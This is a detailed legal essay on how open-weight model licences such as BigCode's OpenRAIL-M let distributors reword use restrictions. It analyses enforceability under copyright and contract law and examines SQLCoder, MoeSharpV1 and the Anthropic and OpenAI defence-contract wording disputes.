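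Under Creative Commons' *ShareAlike compatibility process and criteria*, someone proposes a licence, and Creative Commons publishes a comparison of its features with those of the ShareAlike licence. The public usually has 30 days to comment. Creative Commons then publishes a decision with reasons. The proposed licence must treat each feature in a closely similar way, but not necessarily identically, and it can add conditions if they don't unduly burden people who reuse the work. Creative Commons may also refuse a licence for reasons its criteria don't list.

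According to its current list, Creative Commons has approved two licences for version 4.0, the Free Art License in October 2014 and version 3 of the GPL a year later, and rejected none. It promises never to remove a licence from the list, which protects everyone who has relied on an approval but also makes a mistaken approval permanent.

Two decisions can be enough for Creative Commons because each covers a standard licence that thousands of people use. A distributor's terms of service belong to one company, which might change them every year, and a steward who held a 30-day consultation on each version would soon fall behind. ShareAlike also protects people's freedom to reuse a work, and a candidate licence has to match only a few structural features, whereas BigCode's clause has fourteen restrictions on behaviour, and changing a single word can narrow any of them.

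Building officials handle one-off requests under the International Building Code, a model code that most American states use in some form. A builder can propose a material or method that the code doesn't mention, and the official must approve it if it satisfies the code's intent and is at least equivalent in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety. For instance, a builder who wants to replace steel columns with engineered timber can submit fire tests and an engineer's calculations. If the official refuses, they must give written reasons, and the builder can appeal to a board.

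The list of qualities rules out one kind of trade-off that BigCode's clause leaves open to argument. Extra strength doesn't make up for poor fire resistance, because the substitute has to be equivalent on both. But a laboratory can set fire to a column and time how long it stands, and there is no comparable test of whether a rewritten restriction on discrimination serves the original's purpose. The official can also order the builder to stop work, which model licensors can't do, and the building stays in place during a dispute.

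### Chains of contracts

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchases, contains hundreds of standard clauses. *52.104 Procedures for modifying and completing provisions and clauses* (2026) prohibits contracting officers, who handle contracts for the government, from modifying a clause unless the FAR authorises it. Where the FAR allows wording "substantially the same as" the printed clause, the officer can adapt the clause to a particular purchase but must keep its salient features and stay consistent with its intent, principle and substance. A variation that fails this test counts as a deviation from the FAR and needs separate authority.

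The officer must also make changes visible. If a contract incorporates a clause by reference, *52.104 Procedures for modifying and completing provisions and clauses* requires the changed wording to go directly below the clause's title and identify the paragraph, sentence or word it alters. Under *552.104 Procedures for modifying and completing provisions and clauses* (2026), staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), a large purchasing agency, should generally modify clauses only for individual cases. If they develop a modification for repeated use, they must send a copy to a designated office. A BigCode distributor who puts the same rewrite into a thousand customer contracts has to show it only to those customers.

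Procurement law has another equivalence test for products. When a construction contract names a brand "or equal", the contractor can propose another. The law firm Cohen Seglias cites a court that defined an equal product as one that serves substantially the same purpose and performs "substantially the same function in substantially the same way". The firm also cites a ruling that the government should list the characteristics it considers essential. If each restriction had a similar list, a distributor would at least know which features of the wording it had to keep.

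The closest match to BigCode's clause is the FAR's rule for subcontracts. Many FAR clauses require the contractor to insert the clause's "substance" in its subcontracts, and some specify that this includes the paragraph that imposes the requirement. BigCode's licence lacks this wording, so the distributor's contract need not tell the next party to pass the restrictions on. Under the FAR, the contractor is still the first to judge whether its wording keeps the substance, and often no official checks that wording before the subcontractor signs.

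The government can, however, hear from companies further down the chain. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a proposed clause on sensitive but unclassified government information. Contractors would pass on the substance of the clause to subcontractors who handle the information, and the subcontractors would report incidents directly to the government and to the company above them. BigCode's licence creates no such line of communication between a recipient and the original licensor.

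A contractor can normally look up the official text and compare. In 2026 it also has to check which official text applies, because the government is rewriting the whole FAR, so even a well-documented baseline needs a version number and a date. The Department of Commerce (2025), for example, told its contracting officers to use revised text from 15 January 2026, before the formal rulemaking had begun. Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* warns that a company may have some contracts under the original FAR, some under the revised text and eventually some under the final version. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that the officials in charge are considering new numbers for all the overhauled clauses to reduce confusion.

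The comparison with procurement fails mainly because the government is a paying customer. It chooses its contractors, can inspect their records and can refuse to pay. BigCode gives its models to strangers for free, so it has none of this leverage.

European data protection law is stricter about responsibility. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller, such as a hospital, decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, such as a cloud company, handles the data on its behalf. If the cloud company hires another firm to store the data, Article 28(4) requires it to impose on that firm "the same data protection obligations" that it owes the hospital.

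In its Guidelines 07/2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, interprets "the same" functionally. The second contract can use different wording as long as the obligations are the same in substance. This is very close to BigCode's option (b), except that it compares duties instead of purposes. A processor that must report a breach within 24 hours could hardly replace that with a duty to report "promptly" and argue that both encourage fast reporting.

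Under the Board's Opinion 22/2024, the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor readily available, however far down the chain. It must also be able to show that they all offer sufficient guarantees, and it should check more thoroughly when the processing is riskier. But it doesn't have to request every subcontract. It decides case by case whether it needs to read one, for example when it doubts that a processor has passed on its obligations.

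So even under a strict law with regulators who can impose fines, nobody reads every contract in advance. The processor makes the first judgment about wording, as a BigCode distributor does. But the processor needs the controller's authorisation before it hires a subcontractor, and under a general authorisation it must tell the controller about each change so that the controller can object. If the subcontractor fails to meet its obligations, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller, so it has a reason to pass on strong terms. Weak ones could leave it paying for the subcontractor's failure. BigCode's licence doesn't make a distributor responsible for what its recipients do with the model.

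These controls depend on the controller knowing who is in the chain. That is feasible for a hospital whose records pass through six companies under contract, but not for a licensor whose model anyone can download, copy and upload again under another name. A hospital can also stop sending records to a subcontractor it no longer trusts, whereas a distributor that already has the weights needs nothing more from the licensor.

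## Who can enforce the clause, and with what remedy?

A licensor who can't cut off a distributor has to sue or credibly threaten to. Suppose a distributor rewrites BigCode's restriction (n), on fully automated decisions, and leaves out asylum. If the new list no longer accomplishes the same purpose, the distributor breached paragraph 5.1 as soon as it shared the model, even if no customer ever misuses it. Now suppose a contractor for an immigration agency gets the model from the distributor and uses it to refuse asylum claims without human review. The distributor's list allows this, although BigCode's forbids it, so it is much less clear whether the contractor has broken any promise it made.

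| Claim | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor against distributor, for weak wording | Copyright | The weights may have no copyright |
| Licensor against distributor, for weak wording | Contract | Federal law may override the claim, and the licensor has little loss to prove |
| Licensor against contractor, for the asylum decisions | Copyright | Using a model for a bad purpose isn't copying |
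| Licensor against contractor, for the asylum decisions | Contract | The contractor may never have agreed to BigCode's terms |
| Distributor against contractor | Contract | The distributor's own wording allows the use |
| Rejected asylum seeker against either company | Contract, as a beneficiary | The licence gives outsiders no express right to sue |

BigCode's members would first have to establish which of them can sue. Under paragraph 13, the contract is between the user and the "Licensor", meaning the rights owners or someone they have authorised. But every contributor grants copyright permission under paragraph 2. A company that contributed to the model might therefore have a copyright claim without being a party to the contract.

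### Conditions and promises

American copyright law distinguishes conditions from covenants. A condition limits the permission, so someone who copies the work without meeting it infringes copyright. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it is a breach of contract. Licensors usually prefer a copyright claim because copyright binds people who never agreed to the license and makes injunctions and substantial damages easier to get.

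The leading case on free licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. The trial judge treated these requirements as promises, but the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they were conditions. The licence gave permission "provided that" the user met them, and under California law those words normally create a condition. The court also accepted that someone who gives software away can have an economic interest in how others share it.

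*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) made the test stricter. MDY sold a bot that played World of Warcraft automatically, though the game's terms banned such bots. Blizzard, the publisher, argued that players who used the bot infringed its copyright, because running the game copies it into memory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the ban was a covenant, and that a breach infringes copyright only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement, since all software is copied into memory when it runs.

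Paragraph 4 of BigCode's licence easily passes the first test, because BigCode called compliance with Attachment A "a condition to the grants". It probably fails the second, because the contractor doesn't copy or distribute anything by refusing asylum claims. The contractor's computer does hold a copy in memory, but Blizzard relied on that kind of copy and lost. So in California, paragraph 4 mostly works as a promise rather than a condition.

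A copyright claim has a better chance under paragraph 5.1, because the paragraph controls sharing and distribution is an exclusive right of the copyright owner. A distributor who shares the model on terms that paragraph 5.1 doesn't permit is probably distributing it without permission. Copyright law may therefore offer a stronger claim over an inadequate paraphrase than over the harm the restriction was supposed to prevent. This reasoning may not apply to hosted services. BigCode counts these as sharing, but a customer who sends requests over the internet never receives a copy of the model, so the provider may have breached the paragraph without distributing anything in the copyright sense.

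### Are the weights protected?

All of this assumes that someone owns a copyright in the weights, but Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that probably nobody does under US law.

One reason is authorship. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have formed the creative elements of a work, and it compares prompting an AI model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar, because developers choose the data and method but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. Their other reason is that weights are functional, and the Copyright Act doesn't protect a "procedure, process, system, method of operation".

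A developer could reply that courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, since *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), although people can hardly read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of a program somebody wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights. This seems right for most of a model, but they had no ruling on weights to cite, so they are predicting what courts would decide.

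A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. BigCode has a better case than a company that trains on everything it can collect, because it chose programming languages and filtered out code without a permissive licence. Henderson and Lemley accept that deliberate filtering could earn some protection. They doubt that this protection would extend to the model, because the model would have to be substantially similar to the data set, and a file of numbers rarely is.

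Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but other software can usually run the same weights. BigCode can't rely on copyright in the software anyway, because its licence states that "Source code is not licensed under this License Agreement". Its drafters may also have doubted that copyright covers the weights, since paragraph 2 grants copyright permission only "where and as applicable".

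Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law, but the answer could differ in the UK. A UK statute protects some computer-generated works with no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection, but while it lasts, a licensor would have a better argument in the UK than in the US.

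### What contract law leaves

If the copyright claim fails, the licensor can still sue for breach of contract. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and American courts disagree about when it preempts contract claims.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Zeidenberg bought a database of telephone listings at the consumer price and resold access to it online, which its licence forbade. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who made it, while copyright affects everyone. The Second Circuit rejected a similar claim in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a song lyrics website, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim was an attempt to control copying, which copyright law governs.

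Henderson and Lemley explain that preemption generally extends to facts and ideas that copyright deliberately leaves free, so a licensor can't avoid it simply by arguing that weights have no copyright. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to recreate the monopoly that Congress had refused it. One appeals court has taken the opposite view about ideas, and Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore it.

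A contract can also fail because it conflicts with the aims of copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup in California rejected X's contract claims against a business that collected and sold public posts by X's users. He thought that standard terms binding hundreds of millions of people would create a private copyright system. He contrasted them with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. BigCode's licence is closer to X's terms because almost nobody negotiates it.

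Use restrictions should still fare better than the terms in these cases. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy more than it controls copying. Judge Alsup said that ordinary privacy laws would survive. By the same logic, a promise not to automate asylum decisions has little to do with copyright.

The claim over the distributor's wording is more exposed because it concerns distribution, which helps the licensor in copyright but makes the contract claim look like a copyright claim under another name. In a New York federal court, a ruling that weights have no copyright could therefore damage both claims. BigCode's best reply would be that paragraph 5.1 requires distributors to include protective terms in their contracts, which copyright law never entitles an owner to demand. A California judge accepted a comparable argument about open-source software.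 DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that she held a contract claim for source code was not preempted. However, trial court rulings don't bind other judges.

### "Enforceable by who?"

BigScience's earlier licence required distributors to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision by You". Mitchell asked, "Enforceable by who?" The words "by You" could mean that the distributor enforces the restrictions or only that the distributor includes them. On the second reading, the licence doesn't specify who can sue, so under the usual rules the parties can enforce the contract and the copyright owners can enforce the copyright.

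Mitchell imagined a company that improves BigScience's model and a stranger who uses the improved version to harass him. He didn't know whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser. BigCode's version 1 doesn't settle this either. It drops the phrase about an enforceable provision and requires only that the distributor's licence "includes" the restrictions or equivalents, so a distributor can probably comply without ever suing a customer.

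An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties meant to benefit. The California Supreme Court set out the state's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must stand to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

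Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, is testing this idea against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy bought Vizio televisions that ran software under version 2 of the GPL, which requires companies that distribute the software to make its source code available. It sued in October 2021 as a buyer, not as a copyright owner. In December 2023, the judge refused to end the case. Two years later, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025), she issued a provisional ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. She then took the January trial off her calendar shortly before it was due to start, according to Kühn's *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026).

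In February 2026 the judge decided that a jury must resolve the dispute. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that she considered it unsettled whether buyers can enforce the GPL, partly because the evidence about the licence's intent conflicted. The Conservancy also argues that Vizio made it a direct promise through an on-screen menu offering the source code, but the parties dispute the facts of that exchange too. PPC Land reported that the jury trial would begin on 10 August 2026.

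Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would help a rejected asylum seeker only a little. Under the GPL's preamble, distributors must make sure that recipients can get the source code and know their rights, so the GPL is plainly meant to benefit recipients. BigCode's restrictions protect minors, patients and others, but nothing in its licence suggests that the drafters expected these people to sue. A recipient who never got the copy of the licence required by paragraph 5.2(a) would have a better claim, because that duty is owed specifically to recipients.

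The licensor might claim to be a beneficiary of the distributor's contract with the contractor and try to enforce it. This would work against a customer who broke the rewritten restrictions, but not against the contractor in the example, because a beneficiary can't enforce a term the contract doesn't contain.

Clearer drafting could solve part of the problem. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract that expressly allows it, so a distributor could add a sentence giving the licensor that right. Mitchell suggests going further with a licence that requires distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developers. The licence could also let people harmed by a violation sue.

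### The recipient who followed the weaker text

The contractor will argue that it obeyed the only terms it signed. But if the distributor complied with paragraph 5.2(a), the contractor also received BigCode's licence, which still lists asylum among its restricted uses.

Whether that matters depends on where the contractor's permission comes from. BigCode defines "You" to include anyone "making Use of the Model for whichever purpose", which suggests it offers the licence directly to every user. A contractor that relies on this offer must accept Attachment A. But BigCode also lets distributors "sublicense under the terms herein", and those terms allow rewording. On that reading, the contractor's permission comes from the distributor, along with the distributor's restrictions. The GPL family avoids this problem because section 10 of version 3 automatically gives each recipient a licence from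 the original licensors, but BigCode's licence has no such provision.

To win a contract claim, BigCode would have to show that the contractor agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley write that most American courts require only reasonable notice of online terms, but that people often repost open-weight models without asking users to agree to anything. A licence file in a download folder is poor notice if the recipient has just signed a different contract about the same model. BigCode also invited distributors to use their own wording, so a customer could reasonably assume that the new restrictions replaced the old ones. The contractor would therefore probably defeat a claim over its past use. It would probably lose if the distributor's contract had required customers to follow the enclosed licence as well, although that requirement would have left little reason to rewrite the restrictions.

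A valid copyright would make the contractor's position much worse. Good faith is no defence to infringement in the United States, and a distributor can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. If the rewrite fails, the distributor's sublicence might fail too. A customer who uses the model only to write web pages could then rely on BigCode's direct offer, because Attachment A allows that use, but the contractor could not rely on it for its asylum decisions.

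Once the licensor has written to explain the problem, the contractor can no longer claim not to know about it. A judge would also find it easier to restrain future use than to award money for past use. The contractor might recover its losses from the distributor if their contract guaranteed that the product was lawful to use. Paragraph 12 of BigCode's licence allows a distributor to give such a guarantee, but only on its own responsibility.

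### Can a recipient correct the terms?

Section 7 of version 3 of the GPL and AGPL allows recipients themselves to remove a "further restriction" that was added to the standard licence terms.

The database company Neo4j released a product under the AGPL's text plus the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software. John Mark Suhy, who ran PureThink, relied on section 7 of the AGPL to remove the extra clause, but the court disagreed with him. Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes the judge, who pointed out that the AGPL addresses each licensee as "you". Sections 7 and 10 therefore stop a licensee, but not the original licensor, from adding restrictions.

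The Ninth Circuit took the same view in 2022. Mitchell (2022) quotes its holding that a recipient may remove only restrictions "added by an upstream licensee", and notes that the decision isn't binding precedent. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), the trial court explained how the two sections fit together. The case then returned to the Ninth Circuit, where the Software Freedom Conservancy argued that recipients may remove the restrictions even when the original licensor added them (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025). The Free Software Foundation (2025) announced its own brief in that appeal on 3 March 2025.

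BigCode's licence gives customers no right to remove restrictions that a distributor adds, so if a distributor bans use on gambling sites, its customers must follow the ban. When a distributor leaves restrictions out, the licensor needs a different protection. A sentence making Attachment A prevail over any weaker wording would have given the licensor a much better case against the contractor, as long as the contractor had agreed to it.

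### Injunctions and damages

A court order to correct the contract is the most useful remedy against the distributor. The distributor can easily comply by copying Attachment A, which avoids any argument about the attachment's purpose. This remedy is a form of specific performance, an order to carry out a contract, which courts usually grant only if money would be inadequate. A licensor who gave the model away can show that fairly easily. In the Vizio case, Software Freedom Conservancy asks for the source code and no money.

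But a court may still refuse an injunction, as the trial judge did in 2009 after Jacobsen won his appeal. The judge denied him a preliminary injunction because he had not produced evidence of real or likely harm. A model licensor would need to show that customers were misusing the model, or soon would, and customers have no reason to disclose this. English courts are more willing to stop someone from breaking a promise not to do something. That would help more against a user who had agreed to paragraph 4 and broken it than against a distributor who needs to rewrite a contract. The distributor may also be unable to impose the corrected terms on existing customers until their contracts are renewed.

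Damages for breach of contract cover only the loss of the person who sues. BigCode charges nothing for its models, so it loses no sales when a distributor omits a restriction, and a court might award it a token sum. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to have the same difficulty proving harm. The asylum seeker may have lost a great deal but probably can't sue on the contract.

Copyright damages would be a more serious threat. Without proof of loss, an American court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if the infringer was innocent. Alternatively, it can award the owner's losses and the infringer's profits. Awards without proof of loss are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began. The owner of a work first published in the United States must also apply for registration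 and get a decision before suing. The Copyright Office would therefore consider whether a human had authored the weights before a judge considered the rewritten restriction.

### Losing the licence

A breach might also cost the distributor its permission to use the model. Version 1 provides for termination only when a user brings certain patent lawsuits, and it calls the copyright licence "perpetual". A licensor would have to rely on paragraph 4, which makes compliance a condition. This could mean that a single breach ends every permission, or only that the forbidden use was never permitted. The narrower reading seems better, since BigCode included a termination clause for patent lawsuits but not for breaches of the restrictions.

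The BigCode licence doesn't require the licensor to report a breach and allow time to correct it. Under version 3 of the GPL, a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice gets its rights back permanently. If paragraph 5.1 is a condition, a BigCode distributor may have been infringing since the day it first shared the model, and correcting the wording wouldn't undo any earlier infringement. This is harsh when the test is as vague as "the same purpose", and it gives a cautious distributor another reason to copy the original restrictions.

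Losing the licence only matters to someone who needs it to use the model weights. If the weights have no copyright, a stranger who finds them online and never agrees to any terms doesn't need a licence and can keep using them.

### The record so far

Nobody has tested these arguments on an AI use restriction. Henderson and Lemley write in the 2025 version of their article that model creators have suspended some accounts, but that none has sued for money or an injunction over its terms of use. Any later suit to enforce the restrictions in an open-weight licence would be the first of its kind.

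Developers have tried cheaper methods. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to people who had posted its first Llama model without permission, but gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, which it could do because it hosted the model. When people used open image models to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the websites responsible. The models' licences typically prohibited such content, but the city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, which doesn't depend on a licence.

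Henderson and Lemley suspect that large developers have another reason to hold back. Many of them train on material from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that online terms are enforceable could hurt them more than it helped. Losing a case, on the other hand, could establish that nobody has to follow such restrictions. BigCode's members have less to fear from winning, because they trained StarCoder on permissively licensed code, but they would have to pay lawyers for years in the hope of an order requiring a distributor to change its wording.

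## What happened when real parties rewrote restrictions?

No court has ruled on a reworded AI use restriction, so the best evidence of how people handle rewording comes from actual changes and the reactions to them. BigCode's equivalence clause applied to SQLCoder, a model for writing database queries. No such clause applied to the image model MoeSharpV1 or to a dispute over US defence contracts, but there too the people involved disagreed, or could have, about whether the new wording preserved the original protection.

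### SQLCoder and "any purpose"

Defog made SQLCoder by fine-tuning StarCoder to turn plain-English questions into database queries, so paragraph 5.1 required the company to pass on Attachment A or an equivalent.

An early model card met neither option (a) nor option (b). In *Update README.md*, rishdotblog added a section licensing the weights under CC BY-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons ShareAlike licence. It summarised the terms as permission to use and modify the model "for any purpose", including commercially. BigCode permits other licences, but CC BY-SA has no list of forbidden uses. Even if the restrictions have the broadest possible purpose, preventing misuse, a licence without use restrictions doesn't serve it. Permission for "any purpose" also covers writing malware, which Attachment A forbids.

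The early card did require anyone who modified the weights to release them under CC BY-SA too, which BigCode's licence does not. That requirement keeps the model open but doesn't prevent any of the fourteen restricted uses.

On a later card, Defog kept CC BY-SA "with OpenRAIL-M clauses for responsible use attached" but didn't list the clauses. If they are paragraph 4 and Attachment A in full, the new terms satisfy option (a). If they are a paraphrase, someone would have to compare them with BigCode's text under option (b). In the card's next sentence, Defog still tells people they can use the model "for any purpose".

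A court would probably not let that sentence cancel the attached clauses. Defog labelled it a "TL;DR", an informal summary, and courts usually prefer a specific term to a general one. But a customer could argue that Defog wrote both and should bear the consequences of the conflict. Defog could have avoided the problem by writing "for any purpose that the attached clauses allow".

### Can CC BY-SA carry extra restrictions?

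Under CC BY-SA 4.0, people who receive a work may not add terms that restrict the rights the licence grants, whether they share the original or an adaptation. This ban binds recipients, so Defog, as the licensor of its own changes, could attach restrictions, much as Neo4j could add the Commons Clause to the AGPL. But the result is no longer a standard Creative Commons licence, and Creative Commons asks people not to use its name for licences with altered terms.

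The next developer has a worse problem, because Defog's terms and BigCode's may conflict. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes SQLCoder on medical records and publishes the result. Defog's card requires it to use "the same CC BY-SA 4.0 license terms", which would stop it from adding the use restrictions that BigCode's paragraph 5.1 requires. The start-up can obey both only if "the same terms" means CC BY-SA together with the attached clauses, and the card doesn't make that clear.

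A third change concerned only the licence label in the metadata at the top of SQLCoder's Hugging Face model card, which read "other". In *Add more precise license metadata (UI will be cleaner!)*, Ashish08 proposed naming the Creative Commons licence there and linking to the licence file. The proposed name didn't mention OpenRAIL-M. A label doesn't change the terms, so Defog's compliance with paragraph 5.1 would have stayed the same. But a careful user who would read the licence after seeing "other" might think that unnecessary after seeing a familiar name.

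Neither version of the card mentions contact with BigCode. Defog seems to have decided for itself whether its terms were equivalent to the original, and the person who proposed the new label was trying to tidy the interface. Defog now recommends a newer model, but the old model's page still showed 1,214 downloads in a month.

### MoeSharpV1 and the need for a conviction

The developer of MoeSharpV1 kept every restriction unchanged but added a test for when someone has violated the law. The upstream licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted in 2022, forbids, among other things, using the model in any way that violates applicable law or regulation. MoeSharpV1's licence adds that the licensor judges a violation of law "by and only by conviction", because of the presumption of innocence. In the preamble, the developer calls this a libertarian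 reading of the original.

The two restrictions have identical wording, but the added sentence excludes many uses from the restriction. Suppose someone sells generated pictures that copy an illustrator's characters. The illustrator would normally sue for copyright infringement in a civil court, which doesn't convict anyone. CreativeML's list has no separate restriction on copyright, so the seller no longer breaches anything on it. The same is true of many privacy and consumer-protection violations, where a regulator imposes a fine without a criminal trial. Even when the use is a crime, the licensor has to wait for a verdict, and a user the police never identify never breaches the restriction.

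The other restrictions mostly remain. For example, harassing someone with generated images is still forbidden even when it is legal.

The wording also leaves the decision to a criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a licence dispute. The developer has a point, since a hobbyist is badly placed to decide whether a stranger has broken another country's law. But the presumption of innocence protects people from criminal punishment, and losing permission to use a free model is not a criminal punishment. Requiring a court or regulator to have found a violation would have addressed most of the developer's concern and kept civil wrongs within the restriction.

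Like BigCode's 2022 licence, CreativeML calls for the same restrictions "at minimum" and has no equivalence clause. The developer could argue that the restriction is the same and only the explanation is new, but this argument is weak because courts read a document as a whole. BigCode's option (b) probably wouldn't have allowed the change either, because a licence that tolerates unlawful use until someone is convicted hardly accomplishes the purpose of a ban on unlawful use.

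The sentence could also be read more narrowly, as describing only how this developer will enforce the licence. A user could then rely on it against the developer, much as Linux users rely on Torvalds's note, but not against Stable Diffusion's licensors, who never promised to wait for a conviction. No court has chosen between these readings.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The most public argument over reworded restrictions involved the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The companies were negotiating contracts with the department, so either side could refuse the other's wording.

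From March 2025, the Department used versions of Anthropic's model Claude through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the Department used the model nor enforce the policy by technical means. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that, as far as the company knows, the Department didn't object to these restrictions when it began using the models.

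In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping the two bans.

ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If the law already prohibits both, "all lawful uses" and Anthropic's policy forbid the same things, and the Department loses nothing it wanted.

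Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected that premise in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. An "all lawful uses" standard would therefore allow some of the surveillance that the original ban prohibited. His reason for the weapons ban had even less to do with legality, since he thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

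From December 2025 to March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Department, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The Next Web (2026) reports that Michael called the guardrails "just not workable", and that Amodei thought the Department's draft seemed to remove Anthropic's red lines completely. On 15 February, Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchange over legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Shortly before the 27 February deadline, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Department had paired its latest compromise with "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will. If so, the draft had the same defect as a contract that copies a restriction but permits the forbidden use in a schedule at the back.

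### OpenAI's wording

The talks did not produce an agreement by the deadline, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department. OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added a passage on surveillance on 2 March. The table compares these passages with Amodei's public description of Anthropic's exceptions, which is not contract language.

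| Part of the restriction | Anthropic's exceptions | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, added 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance: act | Mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Domestic surveillance, tracking or monitoring |
| Surveillance: purchased data | Included | Not mentioned | Included |
| Surveillance: mental element | None stated | None stated | "Intentionally" and "deliberate" |
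| Surveillance: relation to law | Applies even where surveillance is legal | "As consistent with these authorities" | "Consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons: act | Selecting and engaging targets with no human involved | "Independently direct autonomous weapons" | No change |
| Weapons: condition | None, until the technology and oversight improve | Only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | No change |

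The March passage changes substance as well as style, although OpenAI presented it as a way to make its principles clearer. It expressly covers purchased data, which was Amodei's main example. It also drops any requirement of scale, so deliberately tracking a single American would breach it, even though that would not normally count as "mass" surveillance.

The intent requirement has the opposite effect. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign spy's contacts, and the model also compiles files on thousands of Americans who once visited the same website. Nobody deliberately monitored those people, so a restriction on deliberate monitoring would not cover them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had worried that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. BigCode's intent requirements left a similar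 gap.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the ban reflects existing law, or that the ban extends only as far as the law does. The second reading would again permit "all lawful uses". The first is better supported, because the passage goes on to forbid monitoring through purchased data, which Amodei says is legal to buy.

OpenAI's weapons clause is narrower than Anthropic's exception. Anthropic would have ruled out fully autonomous weapons for now, whatever Department policy allowed. OpenAI's clause applies only if some other rule requires human control, and the Department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says later changes can't weaken the clause because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the published text, however, only the directive on testing autonomous weapons has a date. The sentence that makes the ban depend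 on "Department policy" has none, so whether a later policy could weaken the ban depends on how a court reads that sentence or on terms that OpenAI hasn't published.

### Did the two companies protect the same thing?

OpenAI believes it did at least as well as Anthropic. It claims the same two red lines, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use. Its case depends more on control of the system than on the wording. OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the contract doesn't allow.

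This argument is serious because a strict ban that nobody can monitor may prevent less than a looser one that the supplier can check. Anthropic's wording on weapons was stricter, but it could not see what the Department did. Still, technical control is a different kind of protection from a promise, because a filter blocks only what it recognises and what OpenAI chooses to block. A model in the cloud could also presumably select targets for a weapon that receives instructions over a network.

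According to the court's order, the news site The Information published what it presented as an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The memo was an angry message about a competitor, written within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what Amodei thought than of how the filters work.

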